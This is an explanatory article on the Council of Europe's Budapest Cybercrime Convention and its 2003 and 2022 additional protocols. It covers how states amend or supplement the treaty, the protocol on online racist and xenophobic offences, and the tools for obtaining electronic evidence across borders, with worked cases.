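# The additional protocols to the Budapest Cybercrime Convention, and whether a frontier AI safety protocol could follow their path

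## Why add a protocol to a treaty instead of amending it?

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention, is a treaty on computer crime and electronic evidence. It has two additional protocols, which are separate treaties that supplement it and bind only the states that join them. The First Protocol (2003) covers racist and xenophobic acts committed through computer systems, and the Second Protocol (2022) covers electronic evidence. In 2024 the Council of Europe opened a treaty on artificial intelligence (the AI convention) for signature. A protocol to that treaty might one day address the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. How far the Budapest protocols are a precedent for this depends on what a protocol can do that an amendment cannot.

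### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, is an organisation of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, although every EU country belongs to it. It cannot make laws for its members, so it works largely through treaties. By 2009 it had concluded more than 200, according to its booklet *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009), and almost all of them were open to non-member states.

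The Committee of Ministers, where each member state has one representative, votes on whether to adopt new treaties and protocols. According to the Council of Europe's online treaty glossary, adoption requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all representatives entitled to sit (currently at least 24). Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind any state.

Four countries outside the Council of Europe (Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States) helped to negotiate the Budapest Convention and could sign it on the same terms as members. Many other non-members have joined since. *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026), from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reported that Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party in May 2026. The Council has only 46 member states, so at least 36 parties are non-members, and they have no vote in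 its Committee of Ministers.

### What the Budapest Convention contains

The convention has three working parts: offences, investigative powers and international co-operation. The first requires each party to make nine kinds of conduct criminal in its own law. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a commentary that accompanies the treaty, lists them. Five protect computers and data: illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data, interference with systems, and making or supplying tools for these crimes. The other four are forgery by computer, fraud by computer, child pornography offences and copyright infringement.

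Each party must also give its investigators the power to have stored data preserved quickly, to order its production, and to search for it and seize it. Investigators must also be able to collect traffic data in real time (a communication's origin, destination, route, time and size) and, for serious offences, to intercept the content. These powers apply to the nine offences, to any other crime committed by means of a computer system, and to any crime whose evidence is electronic, so investigators can use them in a murder inquiry that relies on stored messages.

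The co-operation part covers extradition and mutual assistance, the help that one state gives another in a criminal case on formal request. A party that is preparing a full request can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days, and each party must keep a contact point available around the clock. Article 32 lets police access data stored in another party's territory without asking that state if the data are public, or if a person with lawful authority to disclose them consents.

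The convention's parts depend on one another. Its extradition rules, for example, cover only the offences it defines, and only where both states punish the act with a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison. A protocol that adds an offence therefore has to specify how far the convention's existing provisions apply to it.

### How a state joins

A state signs a treaty to show that it intends to join. Until it ratifies, it need not carry out the treaty's terms, but it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. By ratifying, it agrees to be bound, and it has no deadline for doing so. Accession has the same effect in a single step, and states that took no part in the negotiations usually join this way.

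A country can accede to the Budapest Convention only if the Committee of Ministers invites it, and Article 37 requires the existing parties to consent unanimously to the invitation. A June 2024 Council of Europe leaflet describes the treaty as open to "any country", but that is true only if no party objects. The drafters required unanimity because, under the organisation's usual wording, a party that is not a Council member could in theory end up in treaty relations with a state it had opposed.

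A treaty enters into force when it starts to have legal effect. For the Budapest Convention, this required five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. For a state that joins later, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Papua New Guinea acceded on 6 May 2026, so its obligations began on 1 September.

A state that dislikes one provision may be able to make a reservation, a formal statement that excludes or limits the provision's effect on itself. Article 42 of the Budapest Convention permits reservations under only nine listed provisions. One of them, in Article 4, lets a party confine the offence of data interference to cases of serious harm. A state must make its reservations by the time it ratifies or accedes, and can only narrow them afterwards. Because reservations can only reduce a state's obligations,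 states that want to add to the treaty need one of the routes below.

### Amendment, protocol and guidance note

| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Position of a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The Committee of Ministers, then every party | Every party, present and future | It blocks the change for all |
| Additional protocol | The Committee of Ministers, then a set minimum of ratifying states | The states that join | It keeps its existing obligations |
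| Guidance note | All parties, in their consultative committee | Nobody | It blocks the note |

Any party may propose an amendment under Article 44. The European Committee on Crime Problems, an intergovernmental committee on criminal law, then gives an opinion on the proposal. The Committee of Ministers consults the parties that are not members of the Council of Europe and may adopt the text, which takes effect 30 days after every party has given notice that it accepts. A party can therefore block an amendment by not responding, without openly opposing it.

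The Budapest Convention's drafters required every party to accept an amendment so that the convention would develop uniformly, with one text that means the same for everyone. They explained in the Council of Europe's commentary that they had amendments in mind mostly for minor procedural and technical changes, and that major changes could take the form of additional protocols. Amending the convention also gets harder as more countries join, because each new party must accept the next amendment too.

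The convention's final provisions contain no article on additional protocols. Article 46 refers to the parties consulting on "possible supplementation or amendment", and Article 39 lets parties make further agreements on the same matters if these are consistent with the convention's objectives and principles. The detailed rules therefore have to be in each protocol's own text. Drafters can now use the Council of Europe's non-binding model clauses, *Modèle de clauses finales pour les conventions, protocoles additionnels et protocoles d’amendement* (2017). Under these clauses, a state can ratify an additional protocol only if it has already joined the parent convention or does so at the same time. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from member states, though drafters may change both numbers. A state that leaves the convention automatically leaves the protocol.

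The Council of Europe uses both amending and additional protocols, so the word "protocol" alone doesn't show which kind a treaty is. An amending protocol changes a convention's existing articles and generally needs ratification by all the convention's parties. An additional protocol can avoid that requirement because it adds to the existing articles without changing them.

The Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY), where the parties consult under Article 46, issues guidance notes. Each party has one vote, whether or not it belongs to the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Rules of Procedure* (2026) allow the committee to issue opinions on the convention's interpretation, and those it adopts unanimously may become guidance notes. By November 2025 the committee had adopted 14 guidance notes, on subjects including botnets, ransomware and election interference, according to the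 Council of Europe's *Guidance Notes* (2025).

Such notes can apply the convention to many new kinds of attack because it defines its offences without naming particular technologies. A ransomware attack that involves illegal access and data interference, for example, needs no new article. But a note only records how the parties understand the existing text. It is not binding and cannot create an offence or a power that the text does not contain. The parties could instead conclude a formal agreement on interpretation, but all of them would have to accept it, so it would be about as hard to achieve as an amendment.

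The T-CY faced this choice over police access to data in other countries. In December 2012, its working group compared the available instruments in a report for the Council of Europe. It recommended both a guidance note on Article 32, which could be ready soon, and a protocol with new powers and safeguards, which would take longer. The committee decided in June 2013 to start on the protocol but suspended the plan that December. A year later, the same group's *Transborder access to data and jurisdiction* (Council of Europe, 2014) concluded that a protocol was needed but that negotiating one "would not be feasible". Reports of mass surveillance had damaged trust in governments, and the EU had not finished its new data protection law. A European Parliament committee had opposed both a protocol and any guidance that would broaden Article 32.

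The T-CY adopted the guidance note. Under the group's draft, police could use Article 32 to open a mailbox they knew was stored in another party if an arrested suspect freely consented, but service providers were unlikely to be able to give valid consent to disclosing their users' data. So the note clarified the existing rule, and in places gave it a narrow interpretation. Investigators who wanted new powers still needed a treaty, and the Second Protocol did not open for signature until 12 May 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022).

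### Forty parties for, forty-two against

Suppose that 40 of the 82 parties want a new rule and 42 do not.

If the 40 states propose an amendment and the Committee of Ministers adopts it, but the other 42 parties don't accept it, the amendment takes effect for nobody, including the 40 that accepted it. All 82 parties must accept an amendment before it takes effect, so even 81 acceptances would not be enough.

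A guidance note fails too, because it needs unanimous support and doesn't have it. Persuading the 42 would help only if the convention's text already implied the new rule, and even then the note would not be binding.

With an additional protocol, the 40 can ratify and apply the rule among themselves while the 42 continue under the unchanged convention. But the 40 first need an agreed text, and opponents may be able to block it. If the T-CY prepares the draft, it decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of votes cast, so a vote of 40 to 42 fails. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so the draft passes if at least 22 of the 42 abstain, leaving no more than 20 votes against. The Committee of Ministers could also give the drafting to a different committee, as it did for the convention itself.

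The protocol must then pass a vote in the Committee of Ministers, as an amendment would. Only member states vote, so the split among the 82 parties does not decide the result. If 30 of the 40 supporters are members and the other 16 members abstain, the text passes easily. If all 16 vote against it, 30 votes out of 46 fall one short of two-thirds. A protocol therefore needs a fair number of governments that do not want the rule for themselves but will not stop others from having it.

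A new rule on co-operation works between two states only if both have accepted it. If 40 of the convention's 82 parties accepted it, the rule would cover 780 of the 3,321 pairs of states that the convention covers, or under a quarter. Partial acceptance matters less for a duty to criminalise some act at home, since each of the 40 can carry it out alone.

### Three ways for a treaty's scope to widen

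Widening a treaty's scope can mean covering more subject matter, giving authorities stronger powers, or bringing in more states. The First Protocol mainly adds subject matter, in the form of new offences, while the Second mainly adds powers to obtain evidence. Papua New Guinea's accession added a state without changing any rules.

A protocol that extends a convention's subject matter or strengthens its powers often binds fewer states than the convention does. The protocol in the example would apply in 40 states instead of 82. In June 2024 the First Protocol had 36 parties, while the convention had 75. Drafters could try to attract more states by permitting reservations or softening the duties, but the rule would then be weaker. The 2012 working group also noted that a protocol may make the convention's regime less coherent, since officials must check which instruments bind the state they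 are dealing with.

Under the model clauses, a protocol can never have more parties than its convention, but it may attract new parties to the convention. The 2024 leaflet lists access to the Second Protocol among the advantages of joining the Budapest Convention. A state that wants the protocol's faster access to evidence must also join the older treaty.

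## What does the 2003 protocol on racist and xenophobic acts require?

Parties to the First Protocol must make four kinds of online conduct a crime: spreading racist or xenophobic material, making racist threats, making racist insults, and denying or justifying genocide. They must also punish anyone who deliberately helps with these offences. Negotiators had considered making racist propaganda an offence in the Budapest Convention itself, but could not agree.

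### From the convention to a protocol

The Budapest Convention's drafters made child pornography an offence and discussed doing the same for distributing racist propaganda. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003), the idea had significant support, but some delegations had strong concerns about freedom of expression. The drafters left the offence out and asked the European Committee on Crime Problems to consider a protocol. In 2001 the Parliamentary Assembly, an advisory body of members of national parliaments, called for one.

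A new expert committee started work in December 2001, with experts from the United States, Japan and South Africa taking part. It spent much of its first meeting discussing how close speech must come to violence before a state may punish it. According to the European Committee on Crime Problems' *Hate-Crimes Protocol* (2002), a summary of the meeting, the US experts explained that their constitutional law requires an intent to incite violence and a likelihood that violence will follow. They wanted the definition of racist material to cover only intentional incitement to "imminent" violence or discrimination. The French experts replied that a call to kill a group of people is racist whether it sets a deadline of one day or 100 years. The Irish experts wanted a definition wider than incitement, because their own law used that word and had not yet led to a successful prosecution.

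The chairman noted a clear divide between the United States and most of the Europeans. When he suggested adding "hatred" to the definition, the US experts said this would introduce thought control and make the text "totally unacceptable" to their country. They also opposed the words "advocating" and "promoting" as too remote from action. The final definition includes hatred, advocacy and promotion, and does not require violence to be imminent.

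The Parliamentary Assembly thought the drafters had conceded too much. In its opinion on the *Draft additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2002), it called for a further offence of unlawfully hosting hateful messages and argued that the opposition of "a single non-member state", which it did not name, should not override European values. The Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol on 7 November 2002 without any of the Assembly's amendments.

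The protocol opened for signature in January 2003 and entered into force in March 2006. The United States signed the Budapest Convention in 2001 and ratified it in 2006, but ruled out joining the protocol. The US Department of Justice explained in its *Council of Europe Convention on Cybercrime Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* that it did not consider the final text consistent with US constitutional guarantees.

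### What counts as racist and xenophobic material

Article 2 of the Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2003) defines racist and xenophobic material as any text, image or other representation of ideas or theories that "advocates, promotes or incites hatred, discrimination or violence" against a person or group. The hostility must be based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin. Religion counts only when it is used as a pretext for one of these. The definition would therefore cover an attack on a religious group that was really aimed at its members' ethnic origin, but not an attack on a religious doctrine.

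The drafters wanted to target material for the conduct it may lead to rather than the feelings it expresses. They only partly succeeded, because they explained "hatred" as intense dislike or enmity. A text can therefore meet the definition by encouraging a feeling, even if it calls for no particular action.

### The offences and the intent they require

| Offence | Covers private messages? | Intent | What a state may limit or exclude |
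|---|---|---|---|
| Dissemination (Article 3) | No | To distribute the material, including its racist character | Material promoting discrimination without hatred or violence |
| Threat (Article 4) | Yes | To threaten people because of their group | Nothing |
| Insult (Article 5) | No | To insult people because of their group | All or part of the offence |
| Denial or justification of genocide (Article 6) | No | To distribute the material; a state may also require intent to incite | All or part of the offence |
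| Aiding and abetting (Article 7) | Depends on the main offence | That the main offence take place | Nothing separately |

All the offences require intent, but the drafters left the meaning of "intentionally" to national law. This matters most for internet companies, which do not commit an offence by merely carrying or hosting racist material unless they have the intent that national law requires. They also have no duty to monitor what their users post. An accomplice must also want the crime to happen. The protocol does not require states to punish attempts, because much of the conduct it covers is already preparatory.

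The conduct must also be "without right", a phrase from the convention that leaves room for legal defences and for legitimate activities such as academic research and police work. A historian who puts Nazi posters online for study, for example, could rely on that exception.

**Dissemination.** A person can commit this offence by sending material to others, posting it online or compiling links to it. Posts in chat rooms and discussion forums are public, even if the forum requires a password, as long as anyone, or anyone who meets certain criteria, can get one. For a message sent to several people, the relevant factors in the Council of Europe's commentary are the sender's intent, the number of recipients and their relationship to the sender.

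The protocol's article on threats covers threats to commit a serious crime, such as killing someone or badly damaging their property, and each state decides which crimes are serious. Most countries already punished threats in general, but the drafters added the article to leave no doubt that racist threats are criminal.

Article 5 applies to insults, meaning offensive or contemptuous expressions that harm a person's honour or dignity. The expression itself must make clear that the insult is linked to the victim's group. It need not encourage anyone else to hate or harm the victim, so Article 5 covers speech that Article 3 does not.

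**Genocide denial.** Article 6 covers material that denies, grossly minimises, approves or justifies genocide or crimes against humanity. It applies only to events that an international court has established in a final and binding decision. That court can be the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, or a later court whose jurisdiction the state recognises, such as the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia. Recognition by historians or a national parliament is not enough. Future judgments also count, so the offence can cover more events without an amendment to the protocol.

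### How Article 8 brings in the convention's powers

Article 8 of the protocol applies parts of the convention to the new offences. Its first paragraph brings in the convention's definitions, its rules on company liability, penalties and jurisdiction, and some of its final provisions. The protocol has no investigative powers of its own, so the second paragraph brings in those in Articles 14 to 21 of the convention, along with the co-operation rules in Articles 23 to 35.

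An investigator dealing with a racist threat can therefore have the service provider preserve the sender's account data and then order the provider to hand it over. If the provider is in another state that has joined the protocol, the investigator's government can ask that state to do the same.

Many of these powers would have been available anyway, since the convention already applies them to any crime committed using a computer system. Extradition is the clearest addition. Article 8 extends it from the convention's own offences to the protocol's, including racist threats and the dissemination of racist material, subject to the same one-year sentence threshold.

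### What a state may leave out

Article 3 allows two reservations. The first lets a state decline to criminalise material that promotes discrimination without hatred or violence, provided that it offers another effective remedy, for instance in civil or administrative law. If the state's established principles of free expression rule out such a remedy, the second lets it provide none. Neither reservation covers material that promotes hatred or violence, so every party must make distributing such material a crime.

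States have more freedom with insult and genocide denial, because they can exclude either offence or narrow it. For insult, a state may require that the victims were exposed to hatred, contempt or ridicule. For denial and gross minimisation, it may require an intent to incite hatred, discrimination or violence.

Romania used the simplest option and excluded the insult offence. Denmark reserved the right to refrain "fully or partially" from criminalising dissemination, insult and genocide denial. For dissemination, the reservation seems to cover only discrimination without hatred or violence, because Denmark made it "in accordance with" the two paragraphs of Article 3. Without that reference, the wording would appear to go further than the protocol allows.

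Such limits are common. The treaty database of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces statements in which 14 of the protocol's 38 parties restrict at least one offence. Twelve restrict the offence of genocide denial, six restrict the offence of insult and six restrict the offence of dissemination.

Iceland ratified the protocol in January 2023 but sent its reservations in March, after the deadline, explaining that it had left them out through human error. A state's reservations to the convention also apply to the protocol unless the state declares otherwise.

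### A post hosted in another country

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous post on a public forum urges readers to hate an ethnic minority and to refuse its members jobs and housing, but does not threaten anyone or call for violence. The author lives in state A, which has joined the protocol and treats the post as a crime under Article 3. The forum's operator and servers are in state B, which has joined the Budapest Convention but not the protocol, and the post is legal there.

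Police in A can copy the post without B's help, because it is public. To identify the author, they need the operator's account records. A first asks B to have the operator preserve them. B cannot normally refuse on the ground that the post is legal in B, although the convention lets a state reserve the right to do so in some cases.

Preservation only stops the operator from deleting the records. To obtain them, A must make a formal request for mutual assistance, which B will usually handle under an existing treaty between the two states or under its own law. Those rules may require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both states.

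The test is whether both countries punish the conduct, whatever they call the offence, as the Council of Europe explained in its commentary on the convention. If the post had contained a death threat, B's ordinary law on threats would have been enough, even if B had no law on racist threats. But B does not punish what this author did under any name, so it can refuse, and A may never find out who wrote the post. Extradition would fail for the same reason if the author had moved to B.

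B may have other grounds for refusal even if it does not insist on dual criminality. Where the two states have no assistance treaty, the convention lets B refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests. The drafters wanted states to use these grounds sparingly and not to rule out whole categories of evidence. The US Department of Justice nevertheless said the United States could deny assistance if, for example, a request conflicted with the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. It also noted that the protocol does not oblige countries that have not joined it to help investigate the conduct it prohibits.

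If B joined the protocol, it would have to criminalise this post, which would remove the dual criminality problem. But if the author had only insulted the minority, and B had excluded the insult offence as Romania did, B could still refuse unless another of its laws covered the insult.

A civil case over Nazi material on Yahoo! showed the same conflict of laws. A French court had ordered the company to block access to the material in France. In 2001 a US court ruled that the order posed a "real and immediate" threat to Yahoo!'s First Amendment rights, according to *Hate-Speech Protocol to Cybercrime Convention* (2002), an American Society of International Law note. An appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2006 without settling the free-speech question.

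### Do reservations and human-rights law answer the free-speech objection?

The US experts objected to punishing speech with no close link to violence and to vague terms such as "discrimination". A speaker who cannot tell where lawful criticism ends may stay silent. The protocol's supporters reply that states can opt out of the parts they cannot accept, and that human-rights law already permits the rest.

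The first reply works well for insult and genocide denial, both of which a state can exclude, but not for dissemination. Even with every available reservation, the United States would still have had to criminalise the promotion of hatred, including where no violence was intended or likely. According to its own experts, its constitution does not allow that.

The preamble states that the protocol is "not intended to affect" established national principles of free expression. A preamble helps with interpretation but does not normally cancel a duty set out in an article. A government might also argue that speech its constitution protects is never "without right", and so never an offence under the protocol. The commentary gives this reading some support by linking the phrase to principles of domestic law, but the reading would make the carefully limited reservations in Article 3 almost redundant.

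The second reply relies on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every Council of Europe member. Article 10 protects even ideas that offend, shock or disturb, but allows some restrictions, including to protect the rights of others. The protocol's drafters also cited the European Court of Human Rights, which had stated in 1998 that Article 10 does not protect denial of clearly established historical facts, such as the Holocaust. The court's statement is good evidence that European states can make such denial a crime without violating the human-rights convention. It supports the insult offence less directly, and courts would still have to judge individual convictions on their facts.

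The European Convention on Human Rights does not resolve free-speech concerns about the protocol for the United States, which is not bound by that convention and protects more speech. Finland, Iceland and Norway are bound by it, but still cited their own free-expression principles when they limited the dissemination offence.

The Parliamentary Assembly, by contrast, called the second reservation to Article 3 "abusive" and wanted it deleted. Deletion would have made the offence more uniform, but it might have kept some of these countries out. On balance, the reservations resolve the objection for states whose laws already punish the promotion of hatred, but a state whose constitution protects such speech has to stay out of the protocol.

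### What the good practice study found

The Council of Europe marked the protocol's twentieth anniversary by publishing a study of how countries apply it. Its Octopus Project, which helps states deal with cybercrime, prepared the study with Alexander Brown of the University of East Anglia. The study was meant to make the protocol easier to apply and increase its membership, according to the announcement, *Countering online xenophobia and racism* (2023).

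France, Germany, Norway, Slovakia and Spain completed a questionnaire for the study, and Brazil and Serbia sent further information. The researchers also drew on academic literature, searched the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and reviewed country reports by the Council of Europe's anti-racism commission, as Brown explained in a presentation of the study, *Implementing the Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime on Xenophobia and Racism*.

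Most of the good practices they found concern enforcement, such as hotlines and websites for reporting hate speech, specialist police units and prosecutors, better statistics, and co-operation between agencies at home and abroad. Courts in some places had interpreted existing laws to comply with the protocol. Brown also listed measures that go beyond the protocol, such as making senior managers of social media platforms criminally liable and amending constitutions to name hate speech as a limit on free expression.

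The study also credited the protocol with some benefits. The Council of Europe's *Implementing the First Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2023), which summarises the findings, lists a more consistent legal framework, clearer rules for service providers and a greater expectation among victims that they will obtain justice. It also reports that co-operation is easier because shared offences help to meet the dual criminality requirement.

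This is limited evidence about how much difference the protocol makes. Only five of its 35 parties at the time completed the questionnaire, and Brazil was not a party. Governments described their own work for a study meant to attract new members. A search for good practices can also miss failures, and it cannot be used to estimate how many prosecutions would have happened without the protocol. The dual criminality point is the most secure, because it follows from the treaty's text. The case for the enforcement measures does not depend on the protocol, since a state can open a hotline or set up a specialist police unit without joining it.

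## How does the 2022 protocol get electronic evidence across borders?

The Second Protocol gives investigators several new ways to obtain records from another country. The most disputed, Article 7, lets an authority in one state send an order directly to a company in another.

### Why mutual assistance was not enough

Investigating even a local crime can require foreign evidence. A fraudster and his victim may live in the same city, but if he used an email account with a foreign company, the police need that company's records to identify him. To get the records in a form that a court would accept, the police usually had to request mutual assistance. The request goes to a central authority (the office that handles such requests, often in a justice ministry), then to its counterpart abroad, and then to a prosecutor or court that can make the company produce the records. The request may also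 need translation.

The Cybercrime Convention Committee (T-CY), which represents the convention's parties, surveyed governments on how well this worked. According to its *T-CY assessment report* (2014), response times of six to 24 months "appear to be the norm", and investigators abandoned many requests. These figures are impressions, because most states could not count their requests for data. Among those that could, Turkey sent 364 requests in 2012 and received 11, and one Romanian prosecution office sent 284 and received 95.

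Investigators had found ways around the delay. Police shared information informally with foreign colleagues roughly 10 to 50 times as often as governments made formal requests, but often could not use it in court. Many authorities also wrote directly to foreign companies, especially American ones, which sometimes answered voluntarily. The conditions for this were unclear, and some countries' courts would accept the answers only after a formal request had confirmed them.

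Investigators most often wanted subscriber information, the data that identify who holds an account. Requests for it took up so much of the authorities' time that the T-CY expected a quicker route for these requests to make the whole system more efficient. Its report listed ideas for a possible protocol, including faster disclosure of subscribers' identities, production orders sent from one state to another, rules for direct contact with companies, and joint investigations. The final treaty includes all of these.

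### Four years of negotiation

The T-CY approved a mandate for the protocol on its own initiative on 8 June 2017. The negotiators began that September and planned to finish by December 2019, but the committee extended the deadline twice. They held ten plenary meetings and 16 meetings of a smaller drafting group. More than 65 meetings took place online during the Covid-19 pandemic. From June 2019 the European Commission had a mandate to negotiate for the EU countries that were parties to the convention. The T-CY approved the draft on 28 May 2021, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 November.

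The negotiators left out two measures that had attracted strong interest: undercover online investigations and the extension of searches from one computer system to others. The Council of Europe explained in its commentary on the protocol that both needed more time and consultation and could go into a separate treaty.

The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. The Council of Europe's web page *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* listed four in late November 2026, so investigators could not yet use the new tools.

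### The seven tools

The FCDO's *Second Additional Protocol To The Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) reproduces the treaty's text for the UK Parliament. Articles 6 to 12 each set out one tool for getting evidence across borders.

| Article | Who asks | Who answers | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6: domain names | An investigating authority | A domain-name company abroad | Identity and contact details of the person who registered a domain | Whatever the request states |
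| 7: direct orders | An investigating authority | A service provider abroad | Stored subscriber information | 30 days, or the order's own deadline if longer |
| 8: orders through the other state | An authority that the requesting state designates | The other state, which compels the provider | Stored subscriber information and traffic data | 45 days to serve the provider, then 20 days (subscriber information) or 45 days (traffic data) |
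| 9: emergency disclosure | The state's round-the-clock contact point | The other state's contact point | Any specified stored data, including content | No fixed number of days |
| 10: emergency mutual assistance | Normally the central authority | Normally the other state's central authority | Any form of mutual assistance | No fixed number of days |
| 11: video conferencing | The central authority | The other state's central authority | Testimony of witnesses and experts | None |
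| 12: joint investigations | Authorities of two or more states, by agreement | The same authorities | Evidence that the team gathers | Whatever the agreement states |

Investigators can use the tools for the same wide range of crimes as the convention's own powers, but only in a specific investigation or prosecution, and not to collect data in bulk. Except in an emergency, the protocol offers no new way to obtain the content of messages, so a detective who wants to read a suspect's old emails still has to make an ordinary request for mutual assistance.

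A state that has joined only the Second Protocol has no duty to use these tools for the First Protocol's offences. In the earlier example of a racist post on a forum in state B, the Second Protocol would not require B to help identify the author if B had not also joined the First.

### Asking a company

**Domain names.** Criminals register internet domains to run fake shops or spread malicious software, for example. Anyone could once look up who had registered a domain, but some of this information is no longer public. Under Article 6, an investigator can ask the company that sold the domain, or the registry that keeps the master list, for the registrant's name, address, email and telephone number. The state where the company is located must allow it to answer but need not require it to. If the company declines, the investigator can ask why, and the two states can consult about other ways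 to get the information.

Article 7 covers direct orders for subscriber information, such as the account holder's name, address, telephone number and payment details. This information can also include some IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), such as the one used to open the account. Some states treat these addresses as traffic data.

Each party must give its own authorities the power to issue such orders. It must also enable companies in its territory to comply, either by removing legal obstacles or by requiring them to respond. A company that complies in good faith must not become liable just for doing so.

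The convention already lets a state order a provider that offers services in its territory to hand over subscriber information. Article 7 of the protocol also covers providers that do not offer services there, as long as they are physically present in another party's territory. A contract with a local firm does not count as physical presence.

### Asking the other state

Under Article 8, an authority in one state sends an order to another state's government, which must make it enforceable there. The receiving state can treat it like a domestic order, endorse it, or issue an order of its own. The company holding the data is then legally bound by its own country to comply. A state may refuse to apply the article to traffic data, but it then cannot request traffic data under it.

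The time limits apply to steps the receiving state controls. That state must make reasonable efforts to serve the company within 45 days of receiving the complete file. It must then order the company to produce subscriber information within 20 days or traffic data within 45. If everyone meets these limits, the company will produce subscriber information within 65 days of the state receiving the file, or traffic data within 90. The limits do not guarantee this, because the company may object or miss its deadline.

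The protocol defines an emergency as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. Examples in the commentary include a hostage-taking, the ongoing sexual abuse of a child and the immediate aftermath of a terrorist attack. A trial date only weeks away does not qualify.

Article 9 lets a state use the convention's network of contact points to request specified data from another state without first making a formal mutual assistance request. The receiving state may accept the request by telephone and ask for the paperwork later. It may also decline to provide the data, but it must answer quickly.

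Article 10 speeds up formal mutual assistance in emergencies. The receiving state must accept the request electronically, keep someone reachable at all hours and, once satisfied that there is an emergency, respond on a "rapidly expedited" basis. This route takes more preparation than Article 9, but it also covers help other than getting data from companies, and the evidence may be easier to authenticate for a trial.

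### Witnesses and joint teams

Articles 11 and 12 fill gaps between states that have no mutual assistance treaty with each other. With a few exceptions, they do not replace existing treaties.

Article 11 lets a court or investigator question a witness or expert abroad by video. The other state may refuse or set conditions. If it agrees, it must try to get the witness to attend, and it pays most of the costs, but not expert fees, translation or extraordinary costs. The requesting state's procedure applies unless it is incompatible with the other state's law. A witness who lies under a legal duty to tell the truth can be punished in the country they testify from.

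Under Article 12, authorities from two or more states can form a joint investigation team. They agree on its purpose, members, duration and rules for using evidence. When the team needs a search in one of the countries, that country's members ask their own authorities to carry it out under national law, and the others don't have to request mutual assistance. A state can require its central authority to sign or approve the agreement. States can also run joint investigations case by case without setting up a team, even if another treaty applies between them.

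### One account, two routes

Suppose a prosecutor in state A is investigating a seller who took payments online and never sent the goods. The seller used an account with a messaging company in state B. Both states have joined the protocol, and B made no declarations or reservations.

The prosecutor first has the company preserve the account records under the convention. She then issues an order under Article 7, which reaches the company on 1 March. The order identifies her office, the company, the offence and the exact data she wants. She attaches the legal basis for the order, the penalties for the offence, a deadline, contact details and a request not to alert the account holder. She does not have to describe the facts of the case. She can write in a language the company accepts for domestic orders, or in any other language it accepts.

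If the company sends the seller's name and address, the procedure is over, and no authority in B need ever have seen the order.

But if the company does not reply, the prosecutor cannot fine it or search its offices, even if her own law allows that against companies at home. She has to wait 30 days, until 31 March, before she can take the next step, or longer if her order set a later deadline. If the company had expressly refused, she could have taken that step at once.

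She turns the order into a request under Article 8. This time she must summarize the facts, explain why the data are relevant, and say why she thinks the company holds them. B can use this information to assess the request, but cannot show it to the company without A's consent. If B has the complete file on 10 April, it should serve the company by 25 May, and the company should produce the data by 14 June. B then sends the data to A without undue delay.

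B may refuse on the same grounds it could use to refuse mutual assistance. These can include a lack of dual criminality, but that is unlikely to matter here because fraud is a crime almost everywhere.

The two routes together took 105 days. If the prosecutor had sent a complete file under Article 8 on 1 March, the deadline would have been 5 May. An Article 7 order is therefore quicker only if the company co-operates, and otherwise it delays her by more than a month. Even 105 days is shorter than the six to 24 months that the T-CY reported, if states keep to the limits.

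### What changes if the company is in Hungary or Costa Rica

Hungary ratified the protocol on 5 February 2026 and Costa Rica on 15 April. *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, reproduces their declarations. Both countries accept direct orders but have added steps.

First, a prosecutor or other judicial authority must issue or supervise the order, or it must be under other independent supervision. The prosecutor in the example meets this condition, but a police officer acting alone would not, even if A's law allowed officers to issue such orders. Neither country can insist on a judge, because a state that makes this declaration has to accept any of these forms of supervision.

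The prosecutor must also notify the authorities at the same time as she writes to the company. In Hungary she notifies the Prosecutor General's office, and in Costa Rica the Public Prosecution. Both countries require this notice in every case, along with a summary of the facts, which the company does not receive. The notified office can tell the company not to disclose the data if disclosure might damage a local investigation or if there would be grounds to refuse mutual assistance. It must then promptly give the prosecutor its reasons. The company can answer without the office's approval, although a state may make companies wait first.

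If Hungary's Prosecutor General blocks the order, the prosecutor can still make a request under Article 8. That request would go to the same office, though, so it would help to resolve the office's objection first.

Both countries require her to approach the company before using Article 8's 65-day route, unless she can reasonably explain why she did not. She might show, for example, that the company routinely ignores orders from her country.

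Each also requires additional supporting information under Article 8, and what it requires will "depend on the circumstances". The drafters had urged states to specify what they would need, but under these declarations a foreign prosecutor cannot know in advance whether her file is complete. This could cause delay, because the 45-day period begins only when the receiving state has everything it requires.

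Costa Rica adds two conditions. It may require companies to consult the Public Prosecution in certain circumstances before disclosing anything. It also accepts Article 8 requests only from the other state's central authority or the authority that state has designated to send them, so in some countries the prosecutor would have to pass her request to another office.

### Should a court in the company's country have to approve?

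None of these steps puts the order before a court in the company's country. Six digital rights groups, including the US-based Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and European Digital Rights (EDRi), made this a central objection in August 2021, when the Parliamentary Assembly was considering the draft. In EFF's *Privacy & Human Rights in Cross-Border Law Enforcement* (2021), the groups asked for Article 7 to be deleted so that all requests for subscriber information would go through Article 8.

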